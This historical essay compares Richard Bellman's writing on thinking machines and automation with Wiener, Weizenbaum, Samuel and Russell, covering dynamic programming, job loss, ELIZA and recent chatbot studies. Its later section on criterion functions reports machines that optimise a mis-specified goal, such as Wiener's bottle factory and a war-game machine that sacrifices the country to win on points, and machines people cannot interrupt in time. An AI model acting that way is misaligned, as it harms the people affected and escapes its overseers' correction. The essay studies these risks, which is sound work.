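# Richard Bellman on Thinking Machines and Their Social Dangers, Compared with Wiener, Weizenbaum, Good, Bostrom and Russell

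## What Bellman wrote about whether computers can think

Richard Bellman (1920–1984) was an American mathematician who invented dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions when each one changes the situation in which the next is made. Between the late 1950s and the late 1970s, he also wrote about whether computers can think and what happens to a society that hands its work to machines.

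Bellman spent two years at Los Alamos during his army service, took his doctorate at Princeton and taught there and at Stanford. He then moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked for the US Air Force. Golomb's memorial tribute, *Richard E. Bellman 1920-1984*, dates the move to 1953, but INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says he took a summer job at RAND in 1948 and a full-time post in 1952. In 1965 he left for the University of Southern California, where he held chairs in mathematics, electrical engineering and medicine simultaneously. He won the first Norbert Wiener Prize in Applied Mathematics in 1970. He published more than six hundred papers, over a hundred of them after brain surgery in the 1970s had left him severely disabled.

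This report compares Bellman with five other writers on the dangers of thinking machines. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the mathematician for whom the prize is named, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and wrote about its social consequences in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist at MIT, built the conversation program ELIZA and later wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which he argued against giving computers decisions that call for human judgment. I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. Nick Bostrom (born 1973), a Swedish philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), his main work on the subject. Stuart Russell (born 1962), a British computer scientist at Berkeley,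 wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) and, with Peter Norvig, a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence.

### Decisions, policies and criterion functions

Bellman thought about minds in the vocabulary of his mathematics, so the vocabulary has to come first. A multistage decision process starts with a system in some state. Someone makes a decision, the system moves to a new state, someone decides again, and so on. Bellman, in *Hierarchies of Control Processes and the Evolution of Consciousness*, wrote p for the state, q for the decision and T(p, q) for the state that follows. A criterion function, K, scores the whole run of decisions. In many important cases it is a plain sum, with one term for each stage:

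K = k₁(p, q₁) + k₂(p₁, q₂) + …

A policy is a rule that gives the decision to take in each state. An optimal policy is one that gets the best score.

David Blackwell, a statistician who reviewed Bellman's first RAND report on the subject in 1953, picked out a small example, which MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books* reprints. A particle is in state 0 or state 1, and we know only the probability that it is in state 1. One operation cuts that probability by a fixed proportion. The other is to look at the particle, which tells us its state. We want the particle in state 0 as soon as possible. A fixed timetable of operations would work poorly because what we see should affect what we do next. A policy instead assigns an operation to every possible value of the probability. For instance, we might apply the first operation while the probability is high and look once it has fallen far enough.

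The gain in labour can be large. Bellman (1956), in *Dynamic Programming*, took a process with ten stages and two decisions at each. Anyone who tries to choose the whole sequence at once faces a problem in twenty variables. Bellman asked instead for the best pair of decisions at each stage, given the current state, which leaves two variables at a time. What allows this is his principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must form an optimal policy for the state it led to. If f(p) stands for the lowest total cost that anyone can achieve starting from state p, and g(p, q) for the cost of the first step, the principle becomes an equation:

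f(p) = the minimum over q of [g(p, q) + f(T(p, q))]

In a problem that requires a sequence of decisions, the best first decision minimises its own cost plus the lowest achievable cost of everything after it. Bellman recalled in his autobiography, *Eye of the Hurricane* (1984), being surprised that the solution to such a problem was a rule rather than a list of numbers. He also wrote that when he looked for a name for the field in 1950, his interests were "in planning, in decision making, in thinking." Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* collects these passages.

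### The quarrel with Simon and Newell

In his first recorded statement on thinking machines, Bellman attacked a talk that the social scientist Herbert Simon gave on November 14, 1957, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, who worked at both the Carnegie Institute of Technology and RAND, and it appeared the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

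The two men divided problems into well-structured ones, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, and ill-structured ones, where the essential variables may be words, the goal may be vague or no workable procedure exists. They argued that most executive decisions are ill-structured and that operations research had hardly touched them. Their remedy was heuristic programming, or writing programs that search for an answer by rules of thumb. They conceded that working examples were "still very few". Those they gave, in the long extracts that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints, included their own program for discovering proofs in logic, a program that played checkers fairly well, a computer in Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina and another that designed small electric motors. On this basis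 Simon announced that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their range would match that of the human mind in the visible future.

He also forecast that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. He predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

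The society's journal received Bellman's answer on March 20, 1958. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) advised anyone who wants to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country to follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." The name is presumably a play on his principle of optimality.

Bellman's joke reflected a complaint about language. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote his objection that it was "irresponsible" to apply words such as think, learn and create to machines without carefully stating what they meant there. He saw a kind of mysticism in the habit. Simon and Newell (1958), in their *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, took him to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and set out to answer the three charges in turn. Their summary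 shifts his target somewhat, because in the sentence Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Bellman calls the use of undefined vocabulary irresponsible, not the predictions. Simon and Newell defended their vocabulary, writing that they had offered no special explanation because they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

That reply is better than it may look, because it needs no second definition of thinking for machines. If a person who finds a proof is thinking, then on this view so is a program that finds the same proof by similar steps. The reply resembles the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's, although Simon (1998) said in an email that the four forecasts had nothing to do with Turing's test. But the reply works only for someone who already accepts that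 "think" is a word for behaviour, and Bellman wanted a careful statement on that point.

Bellman was right to distrust the timetable in the forecasts, since a computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, forty years after the banquet. The delay has no bearing on whether machines could do these things at all, and Bellman did not deny that they could in either his joke or his complaint about words.

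### Instinct, learning and consciousness as control

In the following years Bellman began supplying definitions of his own, starting with learning. The RAND memorandum *Dynamic Programming, Learning, and Adaptive Processes*, which is very likely his and cites work as late as August 1963, treats an unknown quantity as random, with a known probability distribution. If we do not know the distribution either, we treat that as random too, and so on. The state of the system then has to include our current best estimates as well as the physical facts, much as the probability did in the problem of the particle. Each decision brings new information, which changes the estimates, and the policy takes account of the change.

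Under this definition, learning is first the ability to estimate unknown things well enough that they become known. At the next level, it is the ability to notice that one's model of the uncertainty is too simple and to replace it with a better one. The memorandum develops this into the idea of "levels of intelligence", which it presents as something builders of automata would need.

The memorandum also describes how little the method could do. A digital computer could find the optimal policy by routine for a problem with a handful of state variables, but not for one with ten, because a table that allows a hundred values for each of ten variables has 10²⁰ entries. People make decisions every day using huge amounts of data, conflicting reports and imprecise criteria, but "we have no idea at the present" how they do it. The memorandum suggests that progress would come once someone understood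 the physical basis of human memory. In *Magic, Mathematics and Mystery*, a talk to control engineers in June 1964, Bellman (1964) listed intelligence and creativity among the puzzles that belonged to control theory, though "on a much less precise plane" than the others, which included the reproduction of the cell and the working of the nervous system.

Bellman's fullest account is the *Hierarchies* paper, which he gave to the Sixth Berkeley Symposium on Mathematical Statistics and Probability in the early 1970s. It is four pages long, and he called it a sketch. He proposed that an instinct is a policy, a precise automatic response to a signal. Instincts help an organism survive because there may be no time for conscious behaviour in an emergency. He thought that instinct occurs at several levels and mixes with conscious behaviour throughout, so he did not regard it as merely a low form of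 mental activity.

Bellman identified levels of consciousness with a hierarchy of control systems. In his account, when an organism copes badly, its species survives only if control mechanisms develop that improve its performance. The simplest are feedback devices, which measure a result and correct it, as a thermostat does. These need supervision and adjustment, so a second layer of control systems develops to control them, and then a third above that. Bellman held that nobody can discuss consciousness meaningfully without such levels, that the study of thinking likewise requires "levels and kinds of thinking", and that people who confuse levels end up in paradoxes. He acknowledged that this idea owed a debt to the logician Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which keeps statements apart from statements about statements.

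The paper uses a parallel case from biology to show why the levels matter. Some of an organism's instructions are for issuing other instructions. An error in an ordinary instruction may produce a single faulty organ, but an error in a higher-level one keeps producing errors without end. A biologist therefore learns little from the probability of a mutation without knowing the level at which it occurs.

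The paper describes learning as adaptive control, much as the memorandum does. Curiosity is one of the instincts that go with it, and learning how to learn is the next level up. Bellman then used this scheme to explain why mathematicians had found pattern recognition, language translation and human communication very hard to study. He reasoned that if animals and people do these things by higher-level instincts, they rely on techniques that evolution has selected over hundreds of millions of years, in mechanisms that the brain inherits ready-made for particular tasks, rather than on the mathematics of the last five thousand years. Existing mathematical methods and computers "cannot yet compete" with these mechanisms.

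The word "yet" matters because Bellman was describing the state of the art around 1970, which he explained by the history of two sets of techniques. His definitions are not limited to living tissue, since a policy is a function from states to decisions and a machine can hold one as well as an animal can. He did not draw that conclusion in the paper, but nothing in his scheme seems to rule it out.

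Bellman's account is weakest on consciousness, which he defined as a hierarchy of controls without offering evidence that such a hierarchy produces experience. A factory with three layers of supervisory controllers would seem to have a low level of consciousness by this definition, and readers who find that absurd will say he was no longer talking about consciousness. Still, the definition was the kind of careful statement he had demanded of Simon and Newell. It also changes the question, because if thinking comes in levels and kinds, whether computers can think depends on which level is meant.

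### The book of 1978

Bellman (1978), *An introduction to artificial intelligence: can computers think?*, is an illustrated book of 146 pages with bibliographies and an index, published in San Francisco by Boyd & Fraser. INFORMS lists the title and subtitle in reverse order.

Few people now encounter the book except through one sentence. In "Introduction", the opening chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig list eight definitions of the field, including Bellman's: "[The automation of] activities that we associate with human thinking", with decision-making, problem solving and learning as his examples. The square brackets mean that Russell and Norvig supplied the words inside them, so "automation" may be their paraphrase. The quotation also breaks off before the list of activities ends.

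Russell and Norvig arrange the eight definitions in a grid. One axis separates thought from behaviour, and the other separates likeness to humans from rationality, by which they mean doing the right thing given what one knows. They place Bellman's sentence under "Thinking Humanly". His mathematics would go in the opposite corner, "Acting Rationally", because a rational agent in their sense acts for the best expected outcome, and so does an agent following a policy that maximises the expected value of a criterion function.

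Like the letter of 1958, the definition is carefully worded. It ties the field to activities that people associate with thinking, but a program could carry out all of them and whether it thinks would still be an open question. So the sentence is not evidence that Bellman answered the question in his subtitle either way.

Other documents do not supply the book's answer. The book is not freely available online, and MacTutor's collection of reviews of Bellman's books stops at 1970. Bellman used the phrase "intelligent machines" in the titles of a RAND memorandum of June 1962 and a four-page symposium paper of 1966. The titles show a long interest in the subject but do not reveal his position. The passages that Dreyfus chose from the autobiography end in 1955, with Bellman turning to computers for what they "signified mathematically and scientifically". The available sources therefore establish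 only the book's existence, its question and most of one definition. They do not show whether Bellman repeated in the book the warnings about automation that he had published in 1964.

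## Warnings drawn from what computers were doing to work and judgment

In *On the Explosion of Automation*, a short RAND paper dated February, Bellman (1964) based his warnings on machines already on sale and on the people whose job was to install them. These warnings do not depend on whether computers can think. By automation he meant machines replacing humans, including in the routine decisions of office workers.

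### Bellman's explosion

The best commercial computer was the product of only fifteen years of industrial research. He put it at about the level of the DC-3, a 1930s propeller airliner, on a scale from the Wright brothers' plane to the jetliner. Engineers could already build a better generation and were designing another. Many business procedures remained unautomated only because computers were too small or slow, or because mathematicians and engineers used them badly, and bigger machines would overcome both problems. He therefore considered the previous ten years a poor guide to the next ten.

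Bellman thought that much of the middle class felt safe because it saw automation as a problem for factory workers. But a good deal of white-collar work, he argued, was "paper shuffling accompanied by low-level decision making", and computers using modern mathematical theories could make such decisions faster and more accurately. He knew these theories well, having developed one of them, dynamic programming.

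Bellman was also blunt about his own profession. He wrote that thousands of people now knew how to automate, and that hundreds earned their living by "thinking up ways of removing other people from jobs". He named the experts in operations research, systems analysis and management science. Small consulting firms were losing military contracts and looking for civilian ones. New PhDs in mathematics and physics wanted to be useful to industry, while firms that did not automate looked old-fashioned.

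Bellman then argued that the situation would be as serious without the computer. If razor blades last ten times as long and tennis balls are good for thirty sets, fewer people are needed to make them. American industry had held back some of these improvements, but foreign competition would eventually force it to adopt them. Many other jobs were left over from the war and the postwar defence industry, where people had thought little about cost. Ordinary efficiency methods would eliminate a sizable share of those jobs.

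He said these forces together amounted to "an acceleration of acceleration". The phrase comes from calculus, but he gave no equation for it and did not estimate how many jobs were at risk or when they would disappear.

Bellman admitted that nobody could say much that was definitive about so complex a matter, but he did not think this was a reason to wait. If serious and unpleasant consequences are probable, he argued, "one is justified in taking preventive measures now". He had little patience with people who expected everything to come right after some temporary readjustments "on the parts of others". His reasoning is sound if harm is probable, since unnecessary retraining wastes some money, while retraining that starts after the jobs have gone comes too late for many of the people who held them. But he supported that premise weakly. He called extrapolation meaningless and still judged the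 probability of harm to be high, based only on a list of forces that all pushed in the same direction. He left out opposing forces, such as the new demand that appears when goods get cheaper.

His remedy was retraining, particularly for "personal services of one human being for another". He was fully confident that society could make the change if it gave the matter time and thought, but had no confidence that the process would take care of itself. According to RAND's summary, a second paper from the same year, Bellman (1964), in *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion*, repeats the argument and adds certain professional services to the work left for people. Library catalogues record little more than the title of a third, Bellman (1965), in *Automation, jobs and the golden rule*, but the title suggests that he had begun to treat employment as a moral question.

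### Wiener's letter to the car workers

Norbert Wiener had reached a similar view fifteen years earlier and had tried to act on it. On August 13, 1949, he wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the United Automobile Workers. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, explained that a leading corporation had asked him whether it should go into making automatic control devices. He knew the technical answer was to build a small, cheap, fast computer that would read photoelectric cells and thermometers, turn shafts to work the machinery, and measure the shafts' positions to correct its own errors. Programmers could adapt the same machine to one factory after another, and it would lead to a car assembly line without employees.

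Wiener guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers into the army. He turned the company down, but he saw that refusing achieved little, because somebody else would soon give the same advice. So he suggested to Reuther that the union either produce such machines itself and secure the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea completely. Wiener would support either course and wanted no payment.

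Wiener (1950) argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that an automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He also shared Bellman's view of the office, writing that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor", because it replaces low-level judgment of any kind. He thought the corner grocery and the corner garage would be safe for a time, since their work was too small in scale or too varied to repay the cost of a machine.

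Bellman cited nobody in his February paper, so the resemblance does not show that he took the argument from Wiener. Their arguments also differed. Wiener expected industrialists to take quick profits and leave the public to deal with the damage, and he looked for an organised body with an interest in stopping them. Bellman blamed no class of people and left the remedy to society at large.

Wiener's mood changed more than once. In the revised edition of 1954, he reported two encouraging meetings with business managers and said he was less thoroughly pessimistic. But in *God & Golem, Inc.*, published in the same year as Bellman's two papers, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his approach to the unions never led to the joint planning he had wanted.

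### ELIZA and the loss of responsibility

Joseph Weizenbaum thought the argument about jobs missed the larger danger, that the computer would persuade people they were machines. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) makes fun of the typical essay on the subject, which mentions unemployment and privacy and then promises that better technology will deal with both. Weizenbaum thought the indirect effects of a new technology mattered far more than the direct ones. The microscope, for example, helped to replace the belief that disease was a punishment from God, and so changed how people saw themselves.

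Weizenbaum had come to this fear partly through his own program. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described how a computer could hold a typed conversation without understanding any of it. The program scans a sentence for keywords, chooses the highest-ranked one and tries its templates. One template looks for "you" followed at some point by "me". When a user types "It seems that you hate me", the program discards the opening, keeps "hate" and adds a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it types an empty remark or returns to something the user said earlier.

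Weizenbaum made ELIZA talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem ignorant of the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient credits the therapist with knowledge and insight, and Weizenbaum saw that users did the same with ELIZA. He published an explanation of how the program worked because he expected readers who understood it to stop being impressed.

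Many people were impressed anyway. According to *Computers and the Nature of Man*, a historian's account of the controversy (Grabiner, 1986), some users believed the program could think, and others proposed such programs as a cheap way to give therapy to large numbers of people. These reactions shocked Weizenbaum, who took them as a sign of how widely people already believed that a human being is a complicated machine.

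Weizenbaum replied in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which separates calculation from judgment. A computer calculates with whatever someone has managed to express in a formal language. Judgment about people also draws on what the judge has lived through. Grabiner cites Weizenbaum's example of understanding what someone says against a background of love and trust that a machine cannot share. In a passage he later quoted against his critics, Weizenbaum saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer would acquire its knowledge of the world differently from a person, so its intelligence would always be alien over a certain range of human affairs.

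Weizenbaum also warned about programs that nobody understands. In the 1972 article he praised Dendral, a program for chemistry, and Mathlab, one for mathematics, because each rested on an explicit theory. Programming errors aside, someone who rejects Mathlab's answer is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics. He contrasted these programs with the systems that chose bombing targets in Vietnam, which teams of programmers had patched together until they worked. With no theory to dispute, nobody could challenge the output or had to answer for it, and he wrote that responsibility "has altogether evaporated".

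*Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), an MIT thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, made this idea more exact. Whether a system is comprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and why. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who try to change it. People who rely on a system they cannot follow must either redo its work themselves or accept the result on trust, and Rosenberg thought that in practice they accept it.

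Weizenbaum concluded that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. His main examples were uses that amount to an attack on life itself and uses that replace a person with a machine where people need respect, understanding and love from one another. He also wanted researchers to give up projects whose side effects would be irreversible and hard to foresee.

### The reviewers and Weizenbaum's answer

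John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. Weizenbaum (1976) answered it point by point on April 16 in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He complained that McCarthy was arguing by political association when he traced the book to "new left" politics. McCarthy also took the book to claim that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people, but the passage about intelligence without a bound contradicts that reading.

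McCarthy and Weizenbaum came closest to a real argument over therapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm comes with the cure. He thought a patient whose therapist is a machine would learn to see himself as an object, and he could not call that a cure in the full sense. This answers McCarthy only if such therapy does change how patients see themselves, which Weizenbaum offered as a belief and a fear.

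In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, asked whether ELIZA's users were confused at all, or whether many found the exchange useful while knowing that they were talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could test the benefit of machine therapy. Neither question appears in the draft that Lederberg (1976) emailed to McCarthy on March 19, so he seems to have added them later. He was sceptical of computer therapy but would not dismiss it without evidence, since patients do much of the work of therapy and a machine might help them as a book does. He did accept one part of Weizenbaum's case, that compassion and judgment need a lifetime of having been human.

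Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on Dendral, tried to set out the book's argument as a proof in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976). He found two premises, that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons and that computers can never fully understand human problems. These are supposed to show that we should not let computers deal with human affairs. Buchanan objected that we sometimes want others to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote, so the first premise needs limits that the book does not supply. He also objected that almost any research worth doing has side effects that nobody can foresee.

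His practical answer to the problem of responsibility was that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and is willing to override them, and that a good program can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. I think this is the best reply Weizenbaum received, because it turns his complaint into a requirement for designers. But it works only where programs can meet that requirement, and Lederberg doubted that they always could. He expected the hardest problems to need programs that grow beyond what their programmers wrote, and he thought people could validate such programs only by experience.

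Bellman and Weizenbaum both wrote about computers taking over routine decisions in offices. Bellman focused on the clerks, who would need new occupations, and did not ask who would be responsible for the decisions afterwards. That question was Weizenbaum's main concern, though he also considered the displaced workers. In a 1983 essay for The New York Review of Books, he asked how a society that makes people work for their food would provide for those whose jobs machines had taken.

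### What happened to the jobs

The mass unemployment that Bellman and Wiener feared did not follow. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) says unemployment reached 7% at one point in the early 1960s, when *Life* magazine photographed a new machine tool surrounded by the eighteen workers it could replace. A commission that President Johnson set up in 1964 reported two years later that technology had displaced particular workers but had not caused much of the unemployment. The commission was worried about those with little education.

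Herbert Simon, whose talk of thinking machines had annoyed Bellman in 1957, also took the calmer side in this debate. He called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from worrying about population, poverty and the bomb. Although Simon expected far more of computers than Bellman did, he feared them far less, so people can think highly of what machines can do without being alarmed about jobs.

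Bellman's predictions hold up better over the longer term. Akst cites estimates that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% among those who had not finished high school. The share of men outside the formal labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18%. Trade, immigration, early retirement and more women entering the workforce all contributed, so machines were not the only cause. But manufacturing did stop being a dependable source of jobs, as Bellman had predicted, and employment moved towards services. He was wrong about the speed, and many of the men who lost factory work never made the transition he had confidently expected.

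His warning to paper-shufflers is only now being properly tested. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that after generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. They allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, but technology companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom, and payroll records cannot fully separate the effect of those cuts from that of AI.

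In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, although many of the workers used chatbots and reported saving time. Both results can be true, because an employer who stops hiring juniors harms people who do not yet have the job, and a survey of people at work will tend to miss them. Both studies also use data from before the much more capable systems of 2026, so they are weak evidence that office work is safe.

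### Company from a machine

Bellman wanted to move displaced workers into personal services, which were supposed to remain work for people. But Weizenbaum's ELIZA had already shown that some people would accept a program in place of a therapist. Weizenbaum's 1983 essay attacked a book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck looked forward to robots that would bathe old people, wheel them into the sun and listen to their stories without ever getting bored. If such machines succeed, displaced workers can no longer rely on personal services for jobs.

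Knowing how a chatbot works does not seem to protect people from being moved by it. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that OpenAI's head of safety posted about a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT soon after it gained a voice. This bears on Lederberg's question about ELIZA's users, since someone in that position plainly knew they were talking to a machine.

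*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a larger study by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. It also assigned them to personal conversations, impersonal conversations or a free choice of topic. At first, voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Participants assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier and somewhat less dependent than those who chose their own topics. In every group, the people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

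That last finding sounds like what Weizenbaum feared, but the trial cannot confirm his fear. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it does not show whether using one for a month leaves people better or worse off than not using one.

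A trial at Dartmouth College did include such a comparison, and it comes close to the test Lederberg had asked for. Heinz and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders a chatbot built for therapy and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen more in the chatbot group. Some of the gain may have come from receiving any attention at all, and staff watched the conversations so they could step in. Even so, this result makes it hard to maintain that machine therapy cannot help people. Weizenbaum could accept the result and keep his objection, which never depended on whether the symptoms would go away. He predicted that patients would come to regard themselves as objects, and neither trial measured that.

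## Warnings drawn from the mathematics of goals

Dynamic programming can find the best policy only if somebody supplies a criterion function, the formula that scores a sequence of decisions. In the Berkeley paper on consciousness, Bellman wrote that for many of the most significant control processes, "either no criterion function exists or there are too many of them".

He presented this as a difficulty for mathematics, because dynamic programming and the calculus of variations are hard to apply without one agreed formula. He did not go on to warn that people might supply a poor formula and be harmed by it. He noted that a policy is still a meaningful idea without a formula, and that a computer can simulate what happens when someone follows it. His references include a forthcoming book, written with P. Kell, on simulating the decisions made in psychotherapy. Psychotherapy is a fair example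 of the problem, since few therapists could say what quantity a good session maximises.

### A plant run for earnings

Having too many criterion functions matters when two of them rank the same decisions differently. Suppose the owner of a new plant must decide whether to run it hard or gently in its first year, and wants the highest total earnings over two years. Bellman's method starts with the second year, when a plant worn down by hard running can earn at most 8 and a plant in good condition can earn 10. The owner then adds the first year's earnings, which are 10 for running hard and 7 for running gently. Running hard earns more over the two years, 18 compared with 17.

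Now suppose that running hard also does 5 units of harm, perhaps by polluting a river that the owner does not pay to clean.

| First-year decision | First-year earnings | Best second-year earnings | Total earnings | Total after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run hard | 10 | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| Run gently | 7 | 10 | 17 | 17 |

Counting the harm reverses the choice. Neither calculation contains a mistake, and a faster computer would only reach the first answer sooner. Running hard scored just one unit higher than the next-best policy, so any omitted harm greater than 1 would have made it the wrong choice. The risk grows with the number of policies the computer can search, because the one that scores highest among thousands may do so because of something the formula leaves out.

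Bellman pointed out that an error in an instruction for issuing instructions keeps multiplying, which helps show how far such an omission can spread. He was writing about organisms and did not apply the point to criterion functions, but the structure is similar. A wrong entry in a policy spoils the decision in one state, but the whole policy comes from the criterion function, so an error there can spoil the decision in every state where the missing term matters.

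### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had already treated the choice of purpose as a danger. The article began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. He opened by rejecting the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it and must therefore always remain under its maker's control.

Wiener's evidence was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to favour whatever was associated with winning. He reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. The programmer had chosen the factors and the learning method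 but had not foreseen the strategy.

Wiener then warned that even if people can eventually understand any machine, their understanding is no use if it comes after the machine has finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but fall because they cannot sense the position of their body. Similarly, someone may have a switch that stops a machine but lack the information they need to know when to use it.

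If people cannot predict what a machine will do and cannot correct it in time, they have to get its goal right beforehand. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also considered nuclear war. No machine could learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival. He concluded that we must be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

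Wiener had held this idea since at least 1949. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a rejected newspaper essay from that year in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked.

Wiener came close to Bellman's difficulty from the other side in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964). He held that a machine can learn a task only if there is a clear test of success. He compared a task without one to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where nobody can learn a winning policy because the Queen keeps changing the rules. His practical example was translation. He thought no set of formal rules could define a good translation, so he proposed that an expert human translator teach the machine by correcting it. He also wanted any self-steering car to have a handle that would let him take over. He did not accept fail-safe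 devices as a general answer, because an engineer can design one only against a danger that somebody has already recognised.

Bellman's paper does not cite Wiener. Both men compared levels of decision-making with Bertrand Russell's theory of types, but that similarity is not evidence that either borrowed from the other. Bellman thought the lack of a criterion limited what mathematics could do, while Wiener feared that people would substitute a crude one and let the machine run.

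### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in *Science* on September 16, 1960. Extracts appear in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that someone has not put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions. Freethink's version of the sentence includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who denied this must believe in magic, or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

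This weakens one part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave who ends up managing his Roman master, and warned that the dominance of machines was coming nearer. A slave has wishes of his own that conflict with his master's, so the comparison is much less convincing if a machine has none.

But the machine in the bottle factory can cause harm without a will of its own, while making the bottles its owner asked for. Samuel's term "subsidiary intentions" describes well how this happens. The programmer states a goal, and the machine derives from it steps that the programmer never considered, such as running the plant hard. Samuel showed where a machine's goals come from, but that does not settle whether people will like the results.

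Wiener made a similar reply in 1964, using Samuel's own checkers program. He agreed that "in one sense" the designer had built in the program's intelligence, but wrote that if Samuel had foreseen all its habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. Instead, Samuel lost to it fairly consistently for a time. Wiener conceded that Samuel was no expert at the game and could win again after some instruction and practice, so the example shows that a program can surprise its designer, but not that the designer permanently loses control of it.

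Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener, described Wiener's later concern with automation as almost paranoid and his fears as largely unjustified. Two decades without a disaster are some evidence against a warning of imminent danger, but weaker evidence against Wiener's argument, which was conditional on people using machines that they could not interrupt in time. Samuel also quoted a passage from the calmer paper in which Wiener located the danger of machines in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in any independent will. Samuel took the passage as a sign of complacency, resting partly on a belief in the computer's limits that later progress had overturned.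 But choosing a purpose badly is also a human shortcoming, so the passage applies to the bottle factory too.

### Russell and the standard model

Stuart Russell took up Wiener's argument directly and quotes his sentence about purposes in *Human Compatible*, so in this case the influence is documented. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, also discusses the two men together and calls Wiener's caution "largely disregarded".

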